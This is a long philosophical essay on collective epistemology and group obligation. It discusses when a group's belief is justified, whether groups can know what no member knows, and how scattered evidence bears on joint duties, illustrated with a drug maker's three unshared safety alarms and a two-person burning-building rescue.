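Silva criticises both conditions. Against the first, he imagines jurors who have excellent evidence that a defendant is guilty, but who each privately rely on reading tea leaves to judge that the evidence is strong. In the jury room they don't mention the tea leaves and argue properly from the evidence. The jury's belief in the defendant's guilt seems justified, although no juror's is. He also describes a corporate board that reaches a well-supported view after studying complicated charts. Days later, each member privately begins to doubt the view and suspends judgement, but assumes that the others haven't. They all go on speaking and acting for the board as if the view were true. Silva thinks that the board still believes it and is justified in doing so.

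He objects that the second condition doesn't limit how much deliberation counts. The drug officers needed only two phone calls, but other evidence might emerge only after months of analysis, and it seems harsh to say that this makes a group's belief unjustified all along. We don't judge individuals this way. Someone who trusts a reliable adviser about what the evidence supports can be justified until long reflection shows her that the adviser was wrong. *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* (Brown 2023) also questions this condition, by examining the nature of group evidence and the principles that connect a group's epistemic standing to that of its members.

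Silva proposes instead that a group's belief is justified if the evidence it relies on is sufficient, the total evidence of enough of its operative members contains nothing that undermines this support, and the group believes responsibly. A group believes responsibly when enough operative members fulfil the epistemic duties of their roles and the group properly forms its belief from the evidence. Silva deliberately leaves "enough" vague. Sometimes a leader's evidence is enough by itself, and in a team of equals such as the three detectives, everyone's evidence counts. If the drug officers are equals too, all three alarms count, and the company had no justified belief that the medicine was safe.

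Silva leaves open that a group can be justified in a belief when its members each rely on an inadequate part of an adequate body of evidence. Suppose instead that each officer had overreacted to her one alarm and concluded that the medicine was probably harmful. At a probability of 17%, none of them would be justified, but together they would have enough evidence. The company might then have a justified belief that it would have lacked if its three officers had been careful. Silva notes that one could avoid this result by making it part of each member's role to believe only on adequate evidence. That seems right for safety officers, since weighing evidence is their job.

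Brown objects to the idea that a group's reason for a belief is the sum of its members' reasons. Suppose 60 of 100 scientists believe a hypothesis, 20 for each of three different reasons. If new findings undermine two of the reasons, 40 scientists change their minds and only 20 believers remain. If a group believes what most of its members believe, the group stops believing the hypothesis too. But if the group had believed it for all three reasons, we would expect the surviving reason to go on supporting its belief.

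Dunn raises a related problem for Lackey, using a group of security advisers. Some of them think a country is stable because its economy is sound, and the others because its politics are calm. If the economy then declines, it is unclear whether this counts against the group's belief. In the drug case, pooling the evidence gives a clearer answer. If one of the three alarms turned out to be a data-entry error, and the office that reported it had no other result, the probability of harm would fall from 77% to 46% and the company could keep the medicine on sale.

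Brown proposes that a group believes something for the reason that causes the belief, provided the cause works in a normal way. A group discussion can connect the evidence with the belief, and so can one member whose job is to weigh the evidence. A company might believe that it isn't polluting a river because admitting pollution would be expensive, while all its managers believe the same thing because of the test results. The drug maker's alarms did not cause the company to believe anything about harm, so they were not its reasons for any such belief. They may still have been reasons that it had but failed to use.

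### Knowledge that no member has

In the cases so far, each piece of evidence was in somebody's mind. Some philosophers think that groups can know things that none of their members know. Their standard example is Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on the USS Palau, a US Navy ship. Crew members each supply some of the information needed to fix the ship's position, and the crew steers successfully even though, as the case is usually told, no single sailor knows where the ship is.

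Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, imagine a Pi Society in which a thousand people each memorise a different thousand digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in order. Together they know the first million digits, which no human could remember alone. Hiller and Randall argue that the society would lose this knowledge as soon as somebody destroyed the paper, even if no member noticed. If they are right, what a group knows depends on its documents and machines as well as its members' minds.

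Alexander Bird goes further. Carter describes Bird's best-known case in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*. Dr N. publishes a discovery in a peer-reviewed journal in a little-noticed field. Some years later he is dead, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds it through an index and makes it famous. Bird says that the scientific community knew of the discovery throughout, because the paper was always available to anyone who needed it. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, contrasts this with another of Bird's characters, Dr Q., a recluse who knew her results but died without publishing them, so the scientific community never knew them.

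Bird gives three conditions for a group to count as a knower. It must produce outputs that state propositions, such as journal articles. It must have mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make these outputs likely to be true. And the outputs must feed into the group's actions or its further thinking. Lackey and Povich read him as also requiring that the members who need the information can access it.

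An alarm locked in a regional office resembles Dr Q.'s results, and one in a central database that nobody has opened resembles Dr N.'s paper. But Dr N. reached his conclusion before everyone forgot it, whereas nobody at the drug maker ever concluded the medicine was probably harmful.

Philosophers also disagree about who belongs to the group that knows. Simion and colleagues object that on Bird's view someone who only delivers a laboratory's post would belong to the group, because the post contributes to the discovery. Orestis Palermos requires members both to supply information to the group and to receive information from it. That excludes the person who delivers the post, and also seems to exclude the three drug officers, who send each other nothing. Simion and colleagues think this requirement is too strict, since a committee member who missed the meeting would no longer belong to the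 committee that holds the view. On their account, anyone whose belief the group uses as a basis for its own is a partial contributor.

### The distributed password

Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, gives a case closer to the drug maker's. Mrs Smith owns a lemonade company and protects its secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as she has employees. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells each later employee only that if the previous character is such-and-such, the next one is so-and-so. Only the first employee knows any character, but the employees' combined information entails the whole password. Koscholke argues that the group knows the last character although no member has any belief about what it is, which would refute Lackey's first condition. With two employees, the case has the same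 form as that of the contaminated batch.

He gives three arguments. If we passed written questions into a closed room, the group inside would give the same answers as one person who had memorised the password. It also seems appropriate for the group to act on the password when it wants to reveal the recipe, and on a common view this is appropriate only if the group knows the password. And Mrs Smith could naturally say that she wanted the whole group, but no smaller part of it, to know the password.

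The first two arguments are weaker than they look, because the answers come out of the room, and the password opens the recipe, only after the employees have exchanged their information. By then, at least one of them can work out the last character. Their success shows that they could find out the password, and Lackey can accept that. She distinguishes knowing something from being in a position to know it. If an unopened letter on my desk contains a friend's confession to a crime, I am in a position to know that he committed it, but I don't know it yet.

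Koscholke replies that people know many things they have never thought about. If I know that today is Thursday, I also know that today is Thursday or it is snowing in Peru, even if I have never thought of that sentence. But I can infer this by myself from what I already know, while Mrs Smith's employees have to talk to each other. Koscholke thinks that on balance the group knows the password, but admits that none of his arguments is conclusive.

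The lemonade company's employees at least know that they have parts of one password and can combine them, while the drug maker's officers had no such understanding. So if it is doubtful that the lemonade company knows its password, it is more doubtful that the drug maker knew its medicine was probably harmful.

### Lackey's objection from action

Lackey's main argument against group knowledge that no member has combines two principles, which Povich quotes. The first is that if an agent knows something, it is epistemically rational for the agent to act as if it were true. The second is that a group does something only if at least one member does something that causally contributes to it. Suppose the scientific community approves a drug whose safety depends on Dr N.'s forgotten result. It can do so only through scientists who have never heard of the result, so the approval would be correct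 only by luck. It is therefore not epistemically rational for the community to act as if the result were true, and by the first principle the community doesn't know the result.

She also discusses an imaginary UN commission whose 47 members separately enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically reports this to the New York Times. Nobody on the commission knows this. Lackey doubts that the automatic message is an action of the commission any more than an elevator door's opening is an action. If someone asked the members to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would vote no, because they have no evidence that the birth rate is rising.

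Povich replies that "acting as if" something is true can mean acting *on* one's knowledge, so that the knowledge helps to produce the action, or merely acting *in accordance with* it by chance. Even a person is not rational if what she knows has no influence on what she does. In Lackey's example, Dr N.'s paper had no influence on the approval. Povich therefore adds an automated system to the example. It checks old publications for qualities such as statistical power and passes the good ones to a second system, which recommends drugs for development. A scientist clicks "approve" without knowing about Dr N. The community now acts on Dr N.'s result, and Povich thinks it does so rationally.

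Brown makes a similar reply with a factory that is safe to run only under a complicated condition. Different employees enter different parts of the information, a computer combines them, and the system tells a worker called Jones to start production. Jones needs to know only that she has received the instruction, not that the condition holds. If someone objected that she shouldn't have started production without knowing that the condition was met, she could answer that knowing this was not her job.

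Hiller and Randall say that knowledge makes action rational only in suitable circumstances. Asking the sailors one by one for the ship's position would be useless, because the crew isn't organised to use its knowledge that way. The UN commission could have decided in advance to vote for more funding if the data showed an increase, and left an intern to press the button when the result came in.

These replies show that Lackey's two principles don't rule out knowledge that no member has. But each reply depends on the group having some way to bring the information into a decision, and the drug maker had none. If an officer had withdrawn the medicine because of her one alarm, her decision would have matched what the three alarms together supported only by luck.

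Hiller and Randall accept this limit when they discuss Lackey's case of a missing child, which closely resembles the three alarms case. One Chicago police officer knows that a boy, Jimmy Smith, is missing. Another, who lives next door to Jimmy, saw him leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third saw a boy of the same age in such a T-shirt, walking with a man in a nearby park. No officer knows what the other two know. Lackey takes Bird's view to imply that the police department knows that the boy in the park is probably Jimmy, and finds this implausible. Hiller and Randall agree that the department doesn't know this. The department is like a person who knows three facts but hasn't drawn the conclusion from them.

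They then suppose that all officers must send their reports to a central system, which turns on a light and prints a page when the reports on a missing child fit together. They argue that the department now knows where Jimmy probably is, even if the clerk who carries the page to the mayor never reads it. If the system breaks down without anyone noticing, the department doesn't know, although every officer's mind is in the same state as before. They add that the department without a system should probably be held accountable for not knowing, because it has failed to organise itself for its own aim of finding missing children.

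In a note, they also suggest that this department might have justification for the conclusion without having a justified belief in it. This matters for obligation because Lackey's objection concerns what groups know, and an agent can have evidence for a conclusion without knowing it. The drug maker could have had evidence of harm without knowing that its medicine was probably harmful. In the police case, however, the second officer saw the T-shirt as a neighbour and not in the course of his work, so on Kallestrup's view it is doubtful that the department had all three facts.

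Carter describes a further objection from Lackey. Suppose that scientists who have never heard of Dr N.'s paper come to agree that his result is false, and approve cancer drugs on that assumption. If their belief destroys the community's knowledge, such knowledge will be rare, since scientists often disagree. It would also be arbitrary if members' beliefs could destroy a group's knowledge but weren't needed to produce it. If their belief doesn't destroy it, the community knows that the result is true and believes that it is false. Carter thinks this is a powerful argument against Bird, but adds that more moderate views of group knowledge, at least those that rely on joint acceptance, face similar problems.

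Povich answers that the paper may undermine the scientists' belief rather than the reverse. A scientific community searches its journals roughly as a person searches their memory, and a belief is unjustified if a reliable search would have overturned it. If we treat a drug maker's safety files in the same way, three unread alarms would have undermined its officers' shared view that the medicine was probably safe. Lackey's own full-disclosure test gives the same result, as do the accounts of Silva and of Simion and colleagues. These views differ much more on whether the company also had what it needed to conclude that it should withdraw the medicine.

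### Taken up, retrievable or merely present

The accounts differ over how closely a fact must be connected to a group's decisions to count as the group's evidence. The strictest standard requires that the group believe or know the fact. A looser one requires a working procedure that can bring the fact to bear on a decision when the fact is relevant. The loosest requires only that somebody or something in the group has the fact. Placing the three alarms in different parts of the company shows when each standard counts them as the company's evidence.

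| Where the three alarms are | Taken up | Retrievable by a working procedure | Merely present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety committee has read them together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a database that staff check before each monthly shipment, with the next check still to come | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the same database, which has broken down unnoticed | No | No | Yes |
| In three offices that don't exchange results | No | No | Yes |

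Brown's account is closest to the first standard, although a functionalist may say that a company has taken up an alarm once the alarm guides decisions in one region. Hiller and Randall apply the second standard to knowledge. They would not accept that being able to telephone the officers is enough, because they deny that the police department knew where Jimmy was, even though anyone could have interviewed the three officers. Bird seems to require less, since he emphasises accessibility, but he also says that what matters is whether information can play a part in the group's decisions, and that accessibility is the main way to achieve this. Silva's pool of evidence and Lackey's disclosure test come closest to the third standard, since both count evidence that members have never shared.

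The two stricter standards reward disorganisation. A drug maker whose offices didn't share reports would have less evidence than one whose offices did, and so might have no obligation to withdraw a medicine that its better-run competitor ought to withdraw. Counting evidence that the company should have had removes this advantage. But then the company's original failure is that it didn't set up a way to collect reports, and an individualist will say that the managers were the ones who failed.

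The loosest standard avoids the problem but counts too much as the group's evidence. Hiller and Randall imagine a clue in an old police record, kept in an archive that officers consult only when they have a particular reason to. If the clue counts as the department's evidence, the department may be obligated to make an arrest that nobody in it has any reason to consider. Such an obligation could not guide the department any better than one that depended on all the facts. It is easier to defend counting the three alarms as the company's evidence, because each officer's own alarm gave her a good reason to ask for the other two.

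## The view that unorganised people can be obligated together

Strangers at an accident have no offices, files or reporting rules, so they lack most of what might give a drug maker evidence of its own. Some philosophers nevertheless think that strangers can be obligated together. Blomberg and Petersson argue for this with a case in which nobody lacks information.

### The burning building

Fire has trapped three children in a building, one in the first room and two in the second. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, run towards it from opposite sides and see each other coming. A rescue takes both of them, because Agnetha has to break in and Benny has the fire extinguisher. They have time to reach only one room, and they can't communicate. Neither faces a serious risk. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The table shows how many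 children they save.

| | Benny goes to the second room | Benny goes to the first room |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to the second room | 2 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to the first room | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that the neighbours ought to save the two children. But individually, Agnetha should go wherever Benny goes, and Benny should go wherever she goes. Both successful combinations are Nash equilibria, meaning neither neighbour could improve the result by switching rooms alone. Caring more about the children wouldn't help, since the neighbours already want the same thing. Game theorists call this situation a Hi-Lo game.

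Blomberg and Petersson object to the proposal that Agnetha should treat Benny's two choices as equally likely. On that assumption, she would save one child on average by going to the second room and half a child by going to the first. They argue that Benny, reasoning in the same way, would choose the second room, and that Agnetha could work this out. She would then be inferring that he is more than 50% likely to go there from the premise that he is exactly 50% likely to. Collins thinks each neighbour's confidence in the other can grow step by step in this way until it is justified, but Blomberg and Petersson doubt that the process is rational. They also think it does not help that the better outcome stands out, because the worse one stands out too, as the worst of the equilibria.

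However, Agnetha doesn't need much confidence in Benny. If the probability that he goes to the second room is *p*, she saves 2*p* children on average by going there and 1 − *p* by going to the first room. The second room is better whenever *p* is above one third, and her experience of other people surely justifies a higher figure. Blomberg and Petersson could answer that even if people usually choose the better room, we still need to explain why they are right to. *Collective Obligations and the Moral Hi-Lo Game* offers an individualist answer, in which the pair's obligation rests on each neighbour's independent obligation to do their part.

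Agnetha can easily answer the question "What ought we to do?" She compares the four combinations as options for the pair, sees that saving two children is best, and infers that her part is to go to the second room. Benny does the same. Decision theorists call this team reasoning.

### What the people must be capable of

Blomberg and Petersson require each person to be able to take up the group's perspective in the very situation they are in, but to have only a general capacity to work out what "we" ought to do. People don't have to use these capacities. If Agnetha and Benny both ran to the second room by luck, they would have done what they ought to do. But without the capacities, they couldn't grasp the reasons that make the joint rescue obligatory. In *Collective blameworthiness and the group's perspective*, Blomberg and Petersson compare this to a parent, who could not be obligated to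 raise a child without being able to see herself as the same person over time and to plan ahead.

Blomberg and Petersson follow the game theorist Michael Bacharach in thinking that people take up a group's perspective because features of the situation prompt them to, not because they choose to. This need not rule out an obligation, because people don't choose to remember their promises either, and we still hold them to what they promised. People are more likely to take up the group's perspective when they share a small space, can talk and depend on one another. So Held's subway passengers can have an obligation together, while people picked at random from around the world can't. Which groups the account covers is therefore partly a psychological question. Experiments have found that people who identify with a group tend to act on its interests, but Blomberg and Petersson know of no test of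 Bacharach's suggestion that mutual dependence is enough to make people identify with a group.

Their full account adds that the joint action must bring about the best available outcome, that the people must be able to perform it together, and that each must be able to identify it as an option for them. This last requirement matters when the evidence is scattered.

Blomberg and Petersson also claim that an obligation is always relative to the perspective of some agent, either "I" or "we". In another of their cases, Agnetha could save one child in room A by herself, Benny could save one in room B by himself, or together they could save three in room C. Suppose that morality lets people give extra weight to saving a child themselves. Agnetha doesn't know what Benny will do, so from her own perspective she may go to room A and be sure of saving someone. From the pair's perspective, she and Benny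 do wrong if she goes there. Blomberg and Petersson think that no neutral standpoint exists from which to decide which perspective she should take, so whether she may go to room A has no answer independent of perspective. This is a serious drawback, because someone who thinks only as "I" has no reason, from her own perspective, to care what "we" ought to do.

### Duties to reason together and readiness to act

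Schwenkenbecher avoids this problem. She holds that people have a joint obligation when each of them has reason to consider the collective option best, to include it among their options and to take steps towards it. Blomberg and Petersson take her to mean that Agnetha and Benny each have a duty to reason as a group, and object that such a duty can be pointless. Suppose both neighbours are weak-willed and know that neither will do their part. Reasoning as a group would achieve nothing, so neither has a duty to do it, and on her account they have no joint obligation. Blomberg and Petersson say the neighbours are still jointly to blame for not saving two children they could have saved, because one neighbour's unwillingness removes the other's opportunity to help but not their joint ability.

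Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, asks instead what members must be prepared to do. One of his examples is the emperor Caligula's bodyguards. Only they could remove him, no guard could do it alone, and surveillance keeps them from plotting. A guard who made the first move without support would suffer terribly. He can't be confident that the others would join him, but they seem to be decent Romans, so he can't confidently rule it out. On Lawford-Smith's account, members of an obligated group must do their part unless they reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. No guard can reasonably believe this, yet none is obliged to start. Aas thinks that the guards together still ought to kill Caligula.

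He therefore holds that a group ought to do something if and only if two conditions are met. The first is that its members ought to be prepared to do their parts once they are sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs. The second is that the group would be likely enough to act if they were all prepared. A guard's obligation is to be ready, so he can meet it even if nothing happens.

In this case the scattered information is about who is willing. The guards seem not to meet the second of these conditions, because if all of them are ready but none can let the others know, nobody will start. Aas needs them to have some way of signalling, and he says elsewhere in the paper that readiness includes using it. Lawford-Smith argues that German officers trusted one another too little for the army to be able to assassinate Hitler. Aas answers that whether the army was able to do so depends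 on what the officers could have done about the mistrust, such as giving up ideas of honour that kept them from lying to the secret police. If people can act together only by communicating, anyone who must be willing to act must also be willing to communicate.

### Whether only agents can have duties

Collins and Lawford-Smith deny that strangers can have a duty together. Collins holds that only agents can have duties and that a group without a decision procedure isn't an agent. Lawford-Smith adds that having a duty requires being able to try, and that only a single agent, which may be an organised group, can try. When beachgoers could save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain, Collins thinks each of them has a duty to help turn the crowd into a group that can act.

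Aas asks what goes wrong if every beachgoer is too lazy to help. None of them could have expected to persuade the rest, so it is hard to see how each could have had a duty to try. Collins has replied to such cases that real people can hardly ever be sure that persuasion would fail. Aas accepts that only agents have duties but argues that the beachgoers together are an agent. If they talk frantically, look for a way to reach the swimmer and fail, we say that they tried to save her. No beachgoer tried to save her alone, since each knew that was impossible, so the crowd must have tried. Blomberg and Petersson don't think the strangers have to form an agent. They hold that several people try together when each tries to do their part.

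The argument from "they tried" relies heavily on a phrase that could be shorthand for each person's trying to help. But the view that only groups with a decision procedure can have duties has its own difficulty. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2020) describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane fell and was hurt. Schwenkenbecher told the other rider, Alice, to take the horses while she attended to Jane. On her reading of Collins, this instruction gave the two of them a decision procedure and so a duty as a group, whereas if they had divided the work by exchanging glances, they would have had only individual duties to coordinate. Schwenkenbecher finds it implausible that a few words could make so much difference, and thinks the riders' duties depend instead on what they could know about the accident and about each other.

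### When only one rescuer knows where the children are

Agnetha doesn't learn what Benny has seen by taking up the group's perspective. An invented variation on the burning building, which isn't in Blomberg and Petersson's paper, shows why this matters. Both neighbours know that two children are in one room and one is in the other. Both also know that Benny has looked through the windows and Agnetha hasn't, so to her the pair is equally likely to be in either room. One room is plainly nearer to both neighbours, so each expects the other to go there if they have no other way to choose. The table gives the average number of children each plan would save, judged before Benny looks.

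| Plan | Children saved on average |
|---|---|
| Both go to the nearer room, wherever the two children are | 1.5 |
| Benny goes to the two children, Agnetha to the nearer room | 1 |
| Benny calls out, and both go to the two children | 2 |

Suppose the two children are in the farther room. If the neighbours can't communicate, Benny does best to ignore what he has seen and meet Agnetha at the nearer room, where they save one child. Their pooled evidence favours the farther room, but if Benny acted on his piece of it, he would go there alone and save nobody.

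If the neighbours can't call out to each other, Blomberg and Petersson should say that they have no obligation to save the two children, because Agnetha can't tell that going to the farther room is the way to save them. It is less clear whether the neighbours ought to meet at the nearer room. That is their best bet, but it doesn't in fact bring about the best outcome, which the account requires. The account would have to refer to the best expected outcome instead, a change like the one that makes drug A the right choice for Jill. Schwenkenbecher's account more easily supports an obligation to meet at the nearer room, since it is about what people should do given what they can know, and it allows joint obligations without communication if the best pattern of action is salient. Aas would probably treat the neighbours like beachgoers who are willing to help but share no language, whom he would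 not blame. Collins and Lawford-Smith would consider only what each neighbour ought to do, given where the other is likely to go.

On all of these accounts, Benny should call out if he can. Blomberg and Petersson can count the call as part of the joint rescue, which Agnetha can identify as an option even before she knows which room it involves. For Aas, being ready to rescue the children includes being ready to shout. Schwenkenbecher discusses a similar case in which it takes two passers-by to save a child from a pond. It would be strange for one to excuse herself by saying she thought the other hadn't noticed the child. Each should find out what the other believes and make sure they both know what is happening. So if Benny says nothing, Agnetha should ask him what he saw.

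If she asks and Benny still won't answer, an individualist will blame only Benny. Blomberg and Petersson say of a similar failure that Agnetha has done nothing wrong herself, but she and Benny together have, and it would be fitting for her to feel guilty as a member of the pair. The individualist's verdict is simpler and seems to omit little. The argument for a joint obligation in the original case was that neither neighbour could work out alone what to do. That argument no longer applies once Benny can call, because he then knows what he should do whatever Agnetha has in mind.

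It applies again if people can share information only at the same time. Suppose three households use one well and each has had an alarm from a water test, with the same probabilities and threshold as in the drug case. Only a household that knows of all three alarms should stop drinking the water. Each can pin up a note, which takes some trouble, but they can't ask one another anything. A single note would leave the other two households one alarm short, so it would be useless. If all three put up notes, every household would know enough to stop. Each household should therefore share its result only if it expects another to, but the three together should plainly share. A duty to share can thus raise the same puzzle as the burning building.

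### Kinds of group ignorance

Schwenkenbecher sorts what a group knows by how many members know it and by whether they know that the others do.

| Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Each member knows the fact, but perhaps not that the others know it |
| Common knowledge | Each member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on |
| Public knowledge | Most members know it, and most know that it is widely known |

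Pooled knowledge, which she has discussed with Olivier Roy, is another kind, close to distributed knowledge. In the varied rescue, the children's location is pooled but not shared knowledge, because only Benny knows it.

How much a gap in knowledge matters depends on the task. The rescue needs both neighbours, so one person's ignorance can make it fail. A choir can perform even if a few singers never heard where the concert is, and a population can have herd immunity against measles once 93–95% of people are immune.

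Groups can also fail because members don't know what the others know. In Schwenkenbecher's example, two friends agree that whoever finds out the time and place of a concert will tell the other. One sends a message and the other reads it but doesn't reply. Both now know where to go, but the sender, not knowing that the message was read, stays at home. The same could happen at the fire if Benny shouts that the two children are in the farther room but can't tell whether Agnetha heard. If she didn't, she will go to the nearer room. A nod from her would tell him that she heard. Without one, by the same arithmetic as before, he should go to the farther room if the chance that she heard him is above one in three.

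Bystanders who each privately suspect an emergency may all stay calm, and each may take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Schwenkenbecher cites studies by Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim in which students concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly thought their fellow students didn't share their view, and more willing once they learned what the others really thought. In such groups, asking others what they think is more reliable than waiting to see what they do.

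Schwenkenbecher also distinguishes people who have considered a claim but don't know that it is true from people to whom it has never occurred. Agnetha is in the first position and can ask where the children are. The drug officer who knew only which factory made the batch may have been in the second. If it had never occurred to any of a group of strangers that there was a danger, Blomberg and Petersson's account would not obligate them together, because none of them could identify anything for the group to do.

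### Obligations to find out together

Schwenkenbecher follows Gideon Rosen in using "epistemic obligation" to mean a moral duty to do things that improve one's knowledge, such as asking questions, taking notes or seeking advice. She adds that these obligations concern other people's knowledge as well as one's own, and that a group can have them together when no member could find something out alone. On the second point, she argues only that if strangers can have moral obligations together, they can have epistemic ones too. Her argument will not persuade someone who, like Collins, denies that strangers can have moral obligations together.

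Held's original paper on the subway passengers contains a version of this idea. If it isn't obvious what strangers should do, she doesn't hold them responsible for failing to do it, but she sometimes holds them responsible for failing to organise themselves so that they could decide. Michael Doan objects that requiring an obvious solution lets people use their uncertainty as an excuse, when finding a solution is often a task for the group. Schwenkenbecher agrees that inquiry is often collective, but she doesn't think people should always keep improving their joint knowledge when they could already do something acceptable. The neighbours at the fire, for example, can't deliberate for long before going in.

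Boyd Millar, in *Shared Epistemic Responsibility*, argues more directly that people have shared epistemic obligations, because there is much we can do together to improve our beliefs. Schwenkenbecher mentions his work when discussing a shared responsibility to counter misinformation. Millar also thinks that someone can deserve blame for a bad belief solely because she belongs to a group whose members together failed to meet such an obligation. The individual's blame would then derive from the group's failure, which reverses the order that individualists prefer.

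Schwenkenbecher says that ignorance is blameworthy when people have violated their individual or collective epistemic obligations, but leaves open who is to blame in a given case. Niels de Haan, in *Collective Culpable Ignorance*, argues that it is sometimes unfair to expect any one person to have avoided her ignorance, but fair to expect several people to have avoided theirs together. They are then culpable together, although none of them is individually, even if they don't form a group agent. The households with the well could be an example. Each reasonably thought that its own note would be useless, but three notes would have warned them all. This verdict assumes that the households could not ask one another anything, whereas most neighbours can talk to each other.

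## Views on which the facts, or the speaker's information, settle what a group ought to do

On one view, whether the three households ought to have stopped drinking the water depends only on whether it was unsafe. Their test results, and whether they could have compared them, would affect whether they deserve blame but not what they ought to have done. Graham (2021) tentatively defends a view of this kind in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In Graham's terms, *objectivists* think wrongness depends on the facts, *subjectivists* think it depends on the agent's own beliefs or evidence, and *ecumenists* think it depends on both.

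Spelman notes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics have all traditionally taken objectivist forms. But Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* that W. D. Ross, who proposed objectivism in *The Right and the Good*, repudiated it in a later book. Thomson eventually moved away from it too, but while she held it, she supported it by pointing to advice. In a passage that Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, she says that when someone asks her for moral advice, she thinks she has to find out what is the case, not just what he believes. An expert who told a drug officer only what the officer's single alarm supported would be a poor adviser.

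An objectivist would say that the drug maker ought to withdraw a harmful medicine whatever anyone knows, and ought to have done so before any office ran a check. Each officer ought to withdraw it in her own region for the same reason. So the officers did wrong along with their company, though the officers at least may have an excuse. If the medicine is in fact safe, nobody had an obligation to withdraw it. On this view, evidence that no member holds can't obligate a group, because evidence doesn't obligate anyone.

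The view has odd implications for sharing information. Suppose the officers would withdraw the medicine if they compared their three alarms. On this view, they ought to compare them if the medicine is harmful, but ought not to if it is safe, because they would take a good medicine off the market. The officers can't use this advice, yet they should obviously phone each other, so an objectivist has to explain why in some other way.

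### An option that is never best

The main objection to objectivism is that conscientious people sometimes rightly choose an option they know is not in fact the best, as Jill does when she gives her patient the drug that only relieves the complaint. The drug maker could face such a choice too. Suppose it could keep selling the medicine but require monthly liver tests, at a loss of 0.15 whether or not the medicine is harmful. The table shows the losses for an officer with one alarm.

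| Option | If the medicine is harmful | If it is safe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep selling | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Require liver tests | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

She should require the tests. But she knows that one of the other options would be better, so if objectivism is true, she knows that she ought not to require them. Moore's advice to act on a well-supported guess doesn't help. It would have her keep selling without tests, because that option is 83% likely to be best.

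The same problem arises in another version of the coin puzzle that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss, in which declining to bet pays €5 instead of €10. The agent knows that it objectively ought to bet, because a correct guess would still win €10. It would also know this if declining paid €9, even though a bet wins only €5 on average.

An objectivist such as Graham can reply that conscientious people care both whether they do wrong and how serious the wrong is. Requiring the tests is certainly wrong, but only slightly, whereas selling without tests has a 17% chance of being seriously wrong. If we measure the seriousness of a wrong by how far the act falls short of the best available act, an officer who minimises expected seriousness will always choose the option with the lowest expected loss. This also answers the complaint that the fact-relative "ought" only ranks the options, since degrees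 of seriousness measure how far apart they are.

With this reply, objectivists and people who base obligation on evidence agree about what a conscientious officer would do, but disagree about whether she ought to do it. Objectivists have to accept that good people sometimes knowingly do what they ought not to do. Kiesewetter thinks doing so would be irrational, but Smith's example of Harry suggests that defenders of expected value may also have to accept that good people sometimes do this.

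Objectivists still need to know what a group's evidence is to assess blame. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, describe an anaesthetist who relies on a mistaken chart. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has gone eight hours without food, and this patient, who ate an hour before admission, dies. The anaesthetist caused the death but isn't culpable, because she justifiably believed that the patient's stomach was empty. An objectivist can add that she did wrong but has an excuse.

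Suppose that a hospital porter had seen the patient eating. Whether the hospital has an excuse too depends on whether it knew, or should have known, what the porter saw. So an objectivist needs a theory of group evidence to say whether the hospital deserves blame, though not to say what it ought to have done.

### "Ought" and the information in a conversation

Contextualists hold that a sentence like "The company ought to withdraw the medicine" makes a complete claim only once the context supplies a body of information. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, say that this information need not belong to anybody. It is a set of propositions, and the objective "ought" is the case in which the set contains every truth. The three officers' reports also form such a set, even if nobody has read them together. So a contextualist can say, without deciding which reports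 count as the company's evidence, that the company ought to withdraw the medicine relative to all three reports and ought to keep selling it relative to any one of them.

The speaker's purposes determine which information is relevant. Someone thinking in private usually means what she ought to do given her own information. But people in a conversation tend to treat the problem as shared, so Björnsson and Finlay think they usually mean the combined information of everyone taking part. On this account, the group's combined evidence can be the standard before anyone has shared it. If the three officers join a call and one begins by saying "We ought to keep selling", her statement is already false, because the people on the call have three alarms between them. She may still have been reasonable to think it, because there was only a 14% chance that both colleagues had an alarm too. Björnsson and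 Finlay add that a speaker who knows others have more information should sound less certain and ask them for it.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that good advice can come from someone nobody expected. In the mine case, a physicist running experiments in a neighbouring shaft might arrive with proof that the miners are in shaft A and tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If the rescuers' own "ought" already took account of what she knew, they had no good grounds for deciding to block neither shaft, since they had no idea what such people might know. If it didn't, she isn't contradicting them, just as someone in Anchorage who says "It isn't warm here" doesn't contradict someone in Miami who says "It's warm here."

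One contextualist reply is that what people ought to do depends on the fullest information they will or can get before they have to decide. The physicist arrives in time, so the rescuers' judgement was false but reasonable. Janice Dowell thinks this reply is enough to save contextualism. Björnsson and Finlay disagree, because it implies that the rescuers would have been right if the physicist had kept quiet, and so that she makes their judgement false by helping them. The reply also doesn't cover a physicist who watches over closed-circuit television and can't reach the rescuers, but who would still say that they ought to block A.

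What the drug officers ought to do depends on whether the relevant information is what they *will* get or what they *can* get. An officer who is not going to phone anyone will learn nothing more, so she ought to keep selling the medicine relative to the information she will have. But she ought to withdraw it relative to the information she could have after two phone calls. On the first reading, the officers can make their judgements true by not talking to each other. On the second, the answer depends on how much effort finding out can take before the officers no longer count as able to do it, which is also a problem for theories of group evidence. Björnsson and Finlay leave open exactly how to define the relevant information.

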